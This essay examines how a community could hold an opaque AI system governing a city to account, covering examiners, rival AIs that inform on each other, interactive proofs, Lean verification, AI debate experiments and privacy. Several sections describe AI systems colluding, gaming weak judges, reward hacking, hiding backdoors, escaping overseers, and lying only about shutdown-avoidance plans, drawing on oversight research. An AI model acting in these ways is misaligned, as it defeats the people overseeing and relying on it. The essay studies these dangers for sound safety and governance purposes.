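In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who govern by algorithm owe an explanation to the whole community as well as to the person affected. He starts from the idea that power over people must serve a good purpose, follow proper procedures, and be held by the right party, so a hospital run by impostors would be objectionable even if its patients recovered.

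Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether the powerful are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. They can do this only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them. If those tools are too opaque for anyone to explain, the powerful cannot meet the requirement, even if they produce good results.

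On this view, the city owes residents an explanation of how its system hands out jobs, even if no one complains. That includes residents the system has treated well and those who never use the job exchange, because they share responsibility for how the city is governed. This is an advantage over individual rights like Article 86, which do little for the resident because she doesn't know there was a vacancy to ask about.

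Lazar's requirement seems to allow a delegate to examine the system on citizens' behalf. Citizens must be able to judge whether the power is legitimate, which is different from following every step of a computation. Jurors judge cases that depend on DNA evidence without being able to run the test, because an expert explains the result and the other side can call an expert who disagrees.

An examiner acting for the public has to pass on reasons and evidence as well as a conclusion. A jury that heard only "our expert is satisfied" would be taking a verdict from someone else. METR's November review offers more than a verdict, because it gives reasons for its conclusions and describes the missing evidence, but readers cannot weigh most of what persuaded METR. The public can therefore learn little more than whether a careful organisation was satisfied or worried.

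The Austrian case suggests a better way to use a delegate when a company has real secrets. A court sees everything and decides what the company may withhold, so the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's provide for this. METR can publicly dispute a redaction, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove it.

A general report also can't explain a particular decision. Anthropic rightly keeps customer data from METR, since few users would want an evaluator reading their conversations. But an examiner working under the same terms at the city's company could not find out what the system did to the resident. To get an explanation of her case, she would need an examiner whom she could authorise to open her file.

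### When a proxy gives the public control

Control in Pettit's sense requires influence that is effective, shared by everyone affected, and independent of the goodwill of the powerful. Today's embedded examiners have some influence, but it depends heavily on the goodwill of the companies, which invited them and can decline to invite them back. An examiner who wants to return next year therefore has a reason to be tactful. The residents of a city have no share in choosing METR and cannot dismiss it.

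The best argument for the current arrangements is that they inform institutions the public does control. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors. Legislators could act on such a report whether or not the company agreed with it. Courts can also act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

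An examiner is also another party that the public cannot inspect. The danger this poses depends on what the examiner can do with its information, as it did with the construction blacklist. METR knows a great deal about Anthropic, but it has no customer data and cannot affect anyone's job, so its opacity does not let it dominate the public. An inspectorate set up to protect residents would be much more dangerous if it held every resident's file and could tell the system whom to favour. It might dominate the residents more thoroughly than the company does.

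Only strong examiners can give people much control, and only if people control them in turn, though weak examiners do little harm. Controlling examiners doesn't have to require an endless series of inspectors. The city could appoint them for fixed terms, fund them through a levy on the company, and limit them to finding facts. A court could settle disputes about secrecy. A bad finding could require the council to vote publicly on a remedy, so the examiners would never decide what happens to anyone. Residents could then vote out councillors who ignored the finding.

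The examiners could also reach people who don't know what to ask. Suppose the system makes 100,000 decisions a day, and each month the examiners check 1,000 of them at random and tell the people affected what they found. If 1% of decisions were objectionable, the sample would contain about ten, and the chance of missing them all would be less than one in 20,000. But if only one decision in 10,000 were objectionable, the system would wrong about 300 people a month, and the examiners would miss all of them in about nine months out of ten. Sampling would catch a common objectionable practice quickly, but a resident whom the system treated unusually badly would probably hear nothing. These figures assume that the examiners recognise an objectionable decision when they see one.

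## Checking a system that people cannot understand

Sampling decisions at random helps residents only if the examiners can tell a bad decision from a good one. They often can't if the system reasons in ways no human can follow, and Rost's worry that safeguards would fail together applies to the examiners too. People might address this by using other AI systems to monitor it, or by demanding evidence that they can test without understanding where it came from.

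### Setting AI systems against each other

Brin, who wanted citizens to watch the police, later extended the idea to machines. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023), he argued that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so people should reward them for informing on one another.

The scheme needs rival AI systems that people can tell apart. Brin thinks most people imagine AI as the property of a few companies and governments, as a swarm of copies spreading everywhere, or as a single ruler like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He doubts that AI systems in any of these forms could hold each other to account. He wants developers to produce separate individuals of roughly equal strength instead.

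In Brin's proposal, each powerful AI would register a name and keep a "soul kernel" in one particular piece of hardware. It could do most of its work elsewhere, but a customer or rival could contact the kernel to confirm which system they were dealing with. Brin prefers hardware to an identity code alone because a clever system could forge a code. People and institutions would refuse to do business with a system that had no kernel, and less capable systems would need a registered one to vouch for them. A system that exposed a rival's misconduct would receive memory, processing power or access to physical resources, and nobody would have to list the forbidden conduct in advance.

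In the city, a second system with access to the job exchange could report that the first had withheld a vacancy. The resident would not need to know about the vacancy or file a complaint, and the second system might detect a pattern that a human examiner would miss. Competition authorities already use a similar incentive when they waive the fine for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess.

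Brin argues in *AiLIEN MINDS* (2026) that societies already have the tools for a soft landing with AI. He complains that people who call for kill switches or for teaching ethics to machines overlook how earlier societies coped with disruptive technologies.

### Collusion, unequal rivals and the missing judge

The rivals might prefer to cooperate with each other. Suppose two systems are hiding something worth 1 unit a month to each, with a 99% chance each month that the arrangement survives into the next. Silence is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units to each, so a reward of 50 would not persuade either to reveal it. If the chance were 90%, silence would be worth only 10 units, and the same reward would be enough. People have to set the reward without knowing how much the systems gain from what they are hiding.

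The rival AIs that Brin proposes would also have to inspect each other's operations closely. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that could read each other better found it easier to collude. Brin's *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re: AI?* (2026) describes a study, "Agents of Chaos", in which AI agents in competitive settings drifted towards manipulation, collusion and sabotage. Brin replies that rules can restrain competition, and he has long cited markets, courts and science as examples.

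Keeping the rivals equal would be difficult too. A system that wins extra computing power for exposing a rival becomes better at exposing the next one, so the rewards tend to destroy the equality the scheme depends on. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, suggests rewarding large, well-behaved systems by letting them reproduce by splitting into smaller ones. But the strongest system needs rewards least and has the most to lose by splitting. Brin concedes that some systems will try to cheat, and adds that "there comes a point when you must trust your children". A republican would reply that people who have to trust the system once again depend on its goodwill.

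Someone also has to judge the accusations, and Brin declines to say how the court would work. A system that earns computing power by accusing its rivals has a reason to invent offences. The obvious remedy is to fine a system whose accusation fails. A simple model shows how accurate the judge would have to be for this to work.

Suppose an accuser gains 1 unit when the judge upholds an accusation and loses 1 unit when the judge rejects it, and the judge is right 60% of the time. A true accusation then gains the accuser 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average, and a false one loses 0.2. So a judge only slightly better than a coin toss can reward honest accusers on average and penalize dishonest ones. If the judge does no better than a coin toss, true and false accusations bring the same average return, and no penalty can discourage false accusations without also discouraging true ones.

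The model assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every accusation, but a superintelligent accuser could pick the false accusations most likely to convince the judge. If the judge upheld these 70% of the time, each would earn the accuser 0.4 units on average. People would therefore still need a check they can rely on, although rivalry might give them much better accusations to check.

### The colour-blind checker

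Computer scientists have studied a related problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a much weaker checker that a claim is true. The standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. The checker is colour-blind and cannot tell them apart, but her friend, the prover, says that their colours differ.

She holds one ball in each hand and shows them to him. Then she hides them behind her back and swaps them or not, depending on a coin toss that he can't see. She shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If he can see different colours, he answers correctly every time. If the balls look the same to him too, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

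She ends up almost certain that he can tell the balls apart, although she never sees a difference herself or learns which ball is red. She doesn't need to trust him or know anything about how eyes work.

The test fails if he can work out whether she swapped the balls behind her back. People are bad at behaving randomly. If she chose the swaps herself and he could predict 90% of them, he would pass 20 rounds with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%, even if both balls were red. A system that had read her messages for years might predict her that well. She should therefore flip a coin to decide each swap, which restores the test even if the system can predict her own choices.

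The test shows that her friend can tell the balls apart, but if one ball had a scratch, he could pass without seeing any colour. To conclude that he sees colour, she needs some other reason to believe that colour is the only way he could tell them apart.

Interactive proofs are much more powerful than this example suggests. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a checker who asks random questions can in principle verify a very wide range of mathematical claims, including many that she would never have time to work out herself.

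### Accepting a proof that nobody could find

A written proof can be even easier to check, because the checker doesn't have to ask the prover anything. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function ζ closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years before AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, as thezvi mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

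A proof in Lean consists of very small steps. A program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. This check does not depend on the author's motives or on any insight into why the proof works, so the theorem would be just as true if a deceptive system had written the proof. People can therefore safely accept the result even if they could never have found the proof themselves.

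Mathematicians still have to read the statement. If someone had defined ζ incorrectly, the kernel would have checked a proof of something else. But the statement takes one line, and they can read the definitions behind it much faster than they could follow the proof. They also have to trust the kernel, so its designers keep it small, and other programmers have written independent checkers.

Engineers can prove things about software in the same way. They have proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Nobody knows how to prove much of interest about a network with billions of weights, but the city could place a short conventional program between the system and the job exchange. Engineers could then prove that this program shows each resident every vacancy whose published requirements they meet. The system could not hide any of those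 vacancies from the resident, whatever its goals, even if nobody understood how it worked.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Most of what people want to know about a superintelligence's work isn't in a form that a proof checker can verify. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers to such questions and having a human, or a weaker AI, decide which is right.

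*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a large software change. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value for a particular input. The first traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to a single step and then to which version of a library the company has installed. The human judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

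This can greatly reduce what the judge has to check. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones, there are a million claims six levels down. If the original claim is false, at least one claim at each level must be false too. The critic picks out a false one at each level, so the judge has to check only the one the critic picks at the bottom.

Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, debate with optimal play lets a judge who has only polynomial time answer any question in the class PSPACE. This class contains problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but that may take an astronomical amount of time, such as finding the winner of certain large board games under perfect play.

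The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the false claim. Each debater wins exactly what the other loses, and the judge answers the small final questions correctly.

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters by breaking an easy question into claims that are too hard for anyone to settle. The honest debater may know that there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had appeared in experiments by 2020.

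Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of debate rules for arguments that may contain a mistake neither side can find. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a mistake so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give low probabilities to the doubtful claims, and the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as its opponent.

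These rules also reject some correct arguments. Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps. If the estimator has an independent 1% doubt about each step, the chance that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. An honest prover needs an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities, and it may not be able to find one for some true claims. In those cases, the protocol takes the cautious option and rejects the claim.

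The guarantee of correctness also allows errors on a small fraction of questions. A system could answer ordinary questions honestly and lie only about its plans for avoiding a shutdown, if such questions were rare enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also report that an earlier version of their main theorem contained an error, which three of them later found and fixed. People who intend to rely on such a theorem to control a superintelligence would be wise to have a computer check the proof first.

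### How well weaker judges do

Experiments give some support to having AIs debate before human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated which of two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, was true. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy didn't improve.

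The gain is substantial, but random guessing would have been right half the time. Some judges started below that because the experiment deliberately included many who held a false belief about the subject. Combining the votes of several judges, giving some votes more weight than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% in one test, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

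A debater can also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to influence later judgements. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right. The study used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But a system trying to win would probably select its arguments in much the same way.

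Judging by these numbers, a court for AI accusations might be fragile. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time upholds 42.4% of false accusations. If the reward for an upheld accusation equals the fine for a rejected one, a false accuser loses about 15% of that amount per accusation on average. If rhetoric adds 8.6 percentage points, the judge upholds 51% of false accusations, and the accuser gains slightly on average. The two experiments used different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a modest bias can cancel a modest advantage for the truth.

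Debate seems to work better when the judge can test the critic's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections, for example by working through an input on which the critic said a program failed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

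A reliable judge matters more during training, because the model has time to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. But in early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

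### As the gap grows

None of these judges faced a superintelligence. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had many models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's score in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

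1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind in the game itself therefore wins one time in eleven. A gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues measured both and then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. They assumed that people could use a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one and the stronger one then becomes the next overseer.

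| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that someone hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate did best because stronger models made better judges but were no better at misleading a judge. Still, the chain fails about half the time. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues note that American aircraft must have fewer than one fatality in 100,000 hours, while there are no numerical standards for overseeing AI. Their success rates fall further for stronger systems, and they warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. The results come from models available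 by early 2025, and the relationship could change in either direction.

### When there is no answer key

Almost all of these tests used questions with known answers, which let researchers count the judge's mistakes. The city council would often face questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as which of two plans for keeping the system under control is better.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested AI models on questions like this. They asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written proposals for safety research, and kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one proposal. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did no better than chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

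Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which they had strong confidence. The 77% figure comes from pairs chosen for being clear. It also measures agreement, and experts who agree can be wrong. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, so both might do better with more time.

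*SoundnessBench* (2026) describes a similar weakness. AI judges approved about 65% of research proposals that experts considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, they rejected about 85% of the unsound proposals, but their overall score rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, probably because they also rejected more sound ones. If a superintelligence proposed its own safety measures, a weaker AI judge might well be too lenient or too strict to be useful.

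### Fairness, motives and what to show people

People can demand a proof only of a claim they can state exactly, and some of the claims that matter most to the resident, such as that the system is fair, are hard to state that precisely. Suppose the city's system flags residents it predicts will drop a course. In one district 50 of 100 residents would drop it, and in another 20 of 100 would. In both districts, 80% of the residents the system flags would drop the course, and it flags 80% of those who would.

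| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Would drop the course | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those who would finish | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag means the same thing in both districts, which seems fair. But a resident who would have finished the course is four times as likely to lose her place if she lives in the first district, which seems unfair. With these dropout rates, the system can't equalise all three figures unless it makes no mistakes. Engineers could prove that the system meets whichever standard the city chose, but the city couldn't use that proof to decide between the standards.

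Motives are even harder to check, because no one has an exact definition of "planning to deceive" that engineers could apply to a network's weights. Engineers could try to prove that a system will never take certain actions, but they would need an exact description of its surroundings, including the people it can talk to. The program that protects the job exchange could work perfectly, and the system could still persuade an employer not to advertise a vacancy there.

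The choice of options to show people falls in between. A rule that the exchange must show every suitable vacancy is exact, but when there are 4,000 of them, the order matters more than the list, because few people will read past the first page. The city could require a random order, or newest first, and demand a proof that the exchange follows the rule. It could not get a proof that the order is best for the resident, because that depends on what she wants from her life.

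### Whether checked conduct is enough

When an exact rule covers a choice, a proof may be enough to prevent the system from dominating people in that choice, even if nobody understands the system's mind. Sparrow argued that people would be free only with an AI that *could not* act against their interests. A verified program that leaves the system no way to hide a vacancy meets that condition for one small part of life. The system may still dislike the resident or have plans she would hate, but it cannot interfere with that choice.

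Checks that come after the event offer weaker protection. If the city penalises the system when a rival or an examiner catches it hiding vacancies, the system has a reason not to hide them but still has the power to do so. Whether the penalty amounts to control depends on whether the city can impose it against the system's will. Relying on rival AIs also makes the residents dependent on those rivals, just as a slave whose master fears a powerful neighbour may be safer but now depends on two people he cannot control. The rivals would help to free the residents only if the residents, or institutions that answer to them, had final authority over the rivals too.

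People also have to control the rule itself. A company could prove that its exchange follows a specification the company wrote in its own interest. The resident would then have excellent evidence of how the exchange treats her but no say in the rule it follows. The city would have to publish the rule, let residents challenge it and be able to change it. A programmer can change a short conventional program much more easily than a trained network.

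The more a system can do outside its verified limits, therefore, the more its opaque mind matters. If a system can only propose protein designs, and people test them before using them, its motives can affect little. The city's system talks to residents, employers and doctors all day, and nobody can list every way it might influence them. Proofs can rule out the methods that people have thought of, but a superintelligence may find others.

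Tighter limits would also have a drawback for the resident. Under the verified rule, she would see the poor vacancy straight away and might take it before the better one opened. The city could preserve some of the benefit of looser limits by letting the system recommend that she wait and explain why, while leaving the choice to her. This would again give the system a way to persuade her, but she would know about both the vacancy and the advice.

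## The objection that being fully read is wrong even when it is mutual

Suppose the city's job exchange follows a published rule that residents can change, and a resident can find out as much about the system as it holds about her. The system has still read what she wrote to her sister during her divorce, and she may mind that even if nobody could use it against her. Schneier writes in *Privacy and Power* that mutual disclosure does not address the inherent value of privacy. Roberts's argument doesn't cover her complaint either, because he values privacy for preventing other people from gaining power.

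### Respect without looking inside

The philosopher Ian Carter came to this subject through a puzzle about equality. Most people believe that everyone has the same basic moral status. But that status seems to come from the abilities to reason, judge and understand one's situation, and people have these abilities to different degrees. If people deserve respect because of these abilities, those who have more of them should deserve more respect.

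John Rawls based people's equality on a "range property", which a person has if her abilities fall anywhere above a minimum. In the same way, every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however close it lies to the edge. This doesn't explain why anyone should ignore the differences within the range. Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, answers that respect requires it. What Carter calls "opacity respect" means dealing with people through their outward features as agents and declining to rank the abilities underneath. Polling stations work roughly this way, since officials check that a voter is on the register but don't test whether she understands the budget better than her neighbour does.

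The city's system does the opposite. It estimates how easily the resident gives up and sends her bill a month late because of her score, while a neighbour with a better score gets his on time. On Carter's view, this fails to treat them as equals, and letting her score the system in return would not put it right. If two colleagues rated each other's willpower every day and shared out work by the ratings, each would wrong the other in the same way.

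It is less clear that reading a machine wrongs the machine. If the system is not the kind of thing people can disrespect, the engineers who examine it wrong nobody, and mutual reading leaves the original wrong in place without adding another. If it is that kind of thing, the range property oddly gives the superintelligence and the resident equal basic status, because both are above the minimum, despite the enormous gap between them. The claim that mutual reading doubles the wrong is therefore most convincing when people read one another.

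### Knowing something and acting on it

People can't forget things at will, so they often couldn't keep a duty not to know them. Bennett (2018), in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, follows Carter in saying that respect mainly limits what people do with their knowledge. Bennett compares this kind of respect to tact. A tactful host who has heard about a guest's bankruptcy talks to him just as before.

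Bennett writes about criminal justice. Suppose psychologists could work out which drug would stop a serious repeat offender from offending, and a court made him take it. Bennett objects that the court would be acting on a study of the offender's inner workings, as if he were a mechanism to adjust. Bennett doesn't object to coercion as such, and accepts that a state may force treatment on someone who would otherwise spread a deadly disease. A court that respected the offender would hold him to account for what he did and base the sentence on the category of offence. Bennett allows that other values might sometimes outweigh this kind of respect.

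Bennett wavers on whether looking is itself wrong, saying that gathering such knowledge may be permissible but also that inquiring into how to alter someone's behaviour violates the demands of respect. If only the use of knowledge matters, a system that read everything about the resident and acted on none of it would not wrong her. The city could then meet the objection fairly easily by sending every student's bill after the first lesson. The resident would keep the benefit, and nobody would need to estimate her resolve.

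Pettit, by contrast, argues that respecting someone means influencing what she believes and intends by giving her reasons, rather than by any means that work. On that account, the system may use what it knows as long as it does so openly. It could tell the resident that she has dropped two courses after early bills and ask whether she would like to pay later. Carter could still object if the system made the offer only to people it judged weak-willed.

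Some people want others to look at them more closely. *Respect as an Object of Equal Distribution?* contrasts Carter's view with Galeotti's view that respect is an act of recognising the individual. A patient whose doctor reads out standard advice without glancing at her notes can also complain that the doctor paid too little attention to her.

In *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, Carter (2022) argues that opacity is appropriate only in some contexts, and that these are also the contexts in which people tend to favour treating one another as equals. Teachers at a music school, for instance, have to judge who plays better, but polling staff should not judge voters. The same system runs the city's clinics, courses and job exchange, so an assessment that is proper in one can easily end up in another.

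Accounts of this respect also differ on who owes it. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguishes a "state only" account, on which the duty holds only between the state and its citizens, from a "twofold" account, on which individuals owe it too and the state owes a wider version of it. Either account would cover the city's system, because it acts for a public authority. The "state only" account would not cover a private company's chatbot, however closely it read people.

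### Han's case against transparency

Carter objects to ranking people, while the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, in *The Transparency Society*, objects to transparency as an ideal. Han writes that when information is very easy to obtain, a society switches from trust to control. Kaltheuner explains in *If Everything Is Reduced to Information This World Will Perish* that this happens because trust exists only between knowing and not knowing. A woman who lends money to a friend needs to trust him only because she can't be certain that he will repay it. Han also thinks that constant openness makes people alike, because it becomes harder to hold a different opinion.

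Kaltheuner sets this against Brin's reciprocal transparency. Han argues that a panopticon without a centre is worse than Bentham's because its inmates expose themselves willingly and believe they are free. The blog Torpedo the Ark quotes his discussion of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wanted people's hearts to be visible and opposed a planned theatre in Geneva because he saw theatres as places of disguise. Han concludes that a morality of total transparency turns into tyranny.

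Kaltheuner also reports Han's point that games depend on secrecy, since two chess players who could see each other's plans would have nothing left to play. This may well apply to politics, where parties need to negotiate and prepare in private. It applies poorly to the job exchange, because the resident isn't playing a game with it and would be glad to know what it will do next.

Muñoz Tobar (2015), in *Transparencia e insubstancialidad de la confianza en la era digital*, identifies a gap in the argument about trust. If everyone knew everything, people would have no use for trust or distrust, so Han can't claim both that transparency makes trust superfluous and that it produces a society of suspicion. Muñoz Tobar thinks that people who talk online still depend on ordinary trust, and that it would be better to say trust is exploited than to say it disappears. That describes the city rather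 well. The resident told her doctor about her health because she trusted the doctor, and the system learned about it too.

Han grants that transparency has a "positive core", and Kaltheuner reports that Han accepts some transparency for the sake of accountability. But because Han sees open government and the exposure of private life as parts of one change, Kaltheuner wonders whether anyone can consistently welcome the first and oppose the second. This seems possible, since publishing a rule for allocating vacancies exposes nobody's private life. It becomes harder when the system's reasons include facts about people.

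### Being known by someone close

Many people want at least one other person to know them thoroughly. If full mutual knowledge were always wrong, the partners in a long and happy marriage would wrong each other by knowing each other so well, which is hard to believe. This is the best reply to the view that reading someone in return only makes things worse. But close relationships usually combine choice, affection and equality, and it matters which of these makes such knowledge acceptable.

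Imagine a husband who secretly reads his wife's diary and leaves his own on the table for her. He loves her, neither has power over the other, and each can learn as much as the other. She can still reasonably be angry, because she didn't choose to let him read it.

A patient may tell a therapist things she has told nobody else. The therapist reveals almost nothing in return and need not be especially fond of her. Patients accept this one-way reading because they chose it for a purpose, the therapist has a duty to keep what they say confidential, and they can stop going. So people can accept being read without affection or mutual openness.

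Equality without choice doesn't produce intimacy either. Two blackmailers who hold each other's worst secrets are equally exposed and may leave each other in peace, but neither would call the other a confidant. Equality matters mainly because it helps make the choice real. If the patient would lose her home by leaving the therapist, her consent would count for much less.

Choice therefore matters most, and it involves more than agreeing once to be read. Friends tell each other things over years, in an order they decide, and keep some things back. If one friend had already read everything in the other's mind, the other could no longer choose what to tell them or when.

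A superintelligence might behave with perfect kindness, but the resident could not tell whether it felt affection or was accurately predicting what she would take for affection. Equality would be even harder for it to offer. Friends who confide in each other each give the other a way to hurt them, but the system could show the resident all its weights without giving her any power over it.

The city can offer people a choice without knowing what goes on in the system's mind. For example, the city could let her use the clinic without opening her messages to the job exchange, and keep a human-run exchange for those who want one. This would work only if many people declined, because if nearly everyone let the system read their messages, it could infer a good deal about the few who refused, as the seller did about a buyer who disclosed nothing.

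### Everyone's secrets in one place

Once the system has read a whole population, full reciprocity also requires people to lose their privacy from one another. Suppose the city has 100,000 residents and lets each of them read everything the system holds. Each resident could then read the other 99,999, and the number of pairs of reader and person read would rise from 100,000 to about ten billion.

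The city could not solve this simply by letting the resident see only the reasons for decisions about her. The system might have given a vacancy to her neighbour because he had just finished treatment for alcoholism and it predicted that work would keep him sober. The true explanation of why she didn't get the job would then reveal his treatment to her. Newell's Charles, who put police footage of his neighbours on a blog, could learn enough about them from losing a few jobs to fill another blog.

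Averages can give people away as well. Suppose the city reports that the 41 people on a street took an average of 6 days' sick leave, and that the 40 who remained after one moved away had taken an average of 5.75. Anyone can multiply and subtract:

41 × 6 − 40 × 5.75 = 246 − 230 = 16.

The person who moved took 16 days. Neither figure reveals this alone, so the city has to consider what people could work out from all its answers together.

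### Disclosing the rules without the files

In 2020 Andrew Trask and colleagues used the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people learn what they need for an agreed purpose and as little else as possible. The city could apply the idea by treating different kinds of information differently.

| What the city discloses | Who sees it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The rules for decisions | Everyone | Whether the rules are acceptable |
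| The purposes for which the system may use each kind of record | Everyone | Whether the clinic's records may affect jobs |
| The log of who opened a file, when and why | The person the file is about | Whether someone looked without a good reason |
| The contents of a file | The person the file is about | Whether the file is accurate |

Estonia already lets people see who has looked up their records in many government databases. The city should not make such a log public, because an entry showing that a debt adviser opened a person's file would reveal that the person was in debt.

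The resident still needs to know that the exchange followed its rules when it compared her with somebody else. A zero-knowledge proof can help because it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The colour-blind checker, for example, learned that her friend could tell the balls apart but not which one was red.

Suppose the rule is that each vacancy goes to the qualified applicant who has been out of work longest. The resident has waited 12 weeks and loses to a neighbour who has waited 31. He does not want anyone to know that figure. The proof could go as follows:

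1. The exchange publishes a "commitment" to each applicant's waiting time. This works like a sealed envelope, since nobody else can read the number and the exchange can't change it later. Each applicant receives the key to her own envelope and can check what is inside.
2. With a suitable type of commitment, anyone can combine the two sealed numbers into a third that holds their difference, which here is 31 − 12 = 19. It stays sealed too.
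3. The exchange writes the difference in binary, as 19 = 0×32 + 1×16 + 0×8 + 0×4 + 1×2 + 1×1, and seals each of the six digits separately.
4. By answering random challenges, the exchange proves that every sealed digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits add up to the sealed difference.

Six such digits can only make a number from 0 to 63, so the difference can't be negative, and the neighbour must have waited at least as long as the resident. She learns that he waited between 12 and 75 weeks. More digits would raise the upper limit, but if she knows who got the job, no proof can hide that he waited at least 12 weeks, because the published rule and the result already imply it.

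The proof also leaves much hidden from her. The exchange might have invented an applicant with a long wait, so an independent office would have to sign each registration. It might have left out a vacancy, so employers would have to post sealed vacancies on a public list themselves. Even with both precautions, the proof covers only one comparison between two numbers. She can't learn from it what else the system has inferred about her, or whether it talked a better-placed candidate out of applying.

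### Limits on what the system may read

The city could instead limit how much the system reads. Brin thinks such rules never work. Republicans disagree among themselves about them.

In *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, Hoye and Monaghan (2015) argue that surveillance has outgrown the institutions republicans usually rely on. The philosopher John Danaher explains two of their reasons in a commentary for IEET, a technology ethics institute. One is that surveillance now works as if it had no agent behind it. So many overlapping and secret systems collect data that removing any single watcher would change little, and people adapt to the network as a whole. The other is that competition between institutions can't restrain them when they can all watch at low cost. Hoye and Monaghan think that competition then maximises domination.

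Danaher doubts the first reason, because Pettit's theory already allows groups to be agents and a complex technological system might count as one. He tends to accept the second, and notes that it contradicts activists who hope to gain freedom by turning surveillance on the people in charge. The police trials and voter experiments don't settle this, because they measured whether watching makes the powerful behave better, not how much power each new watcher gains. But the ten billion pairs of readers in the opened city are what Hoye and Monaghan would expect when watching is easy and everyone does it.

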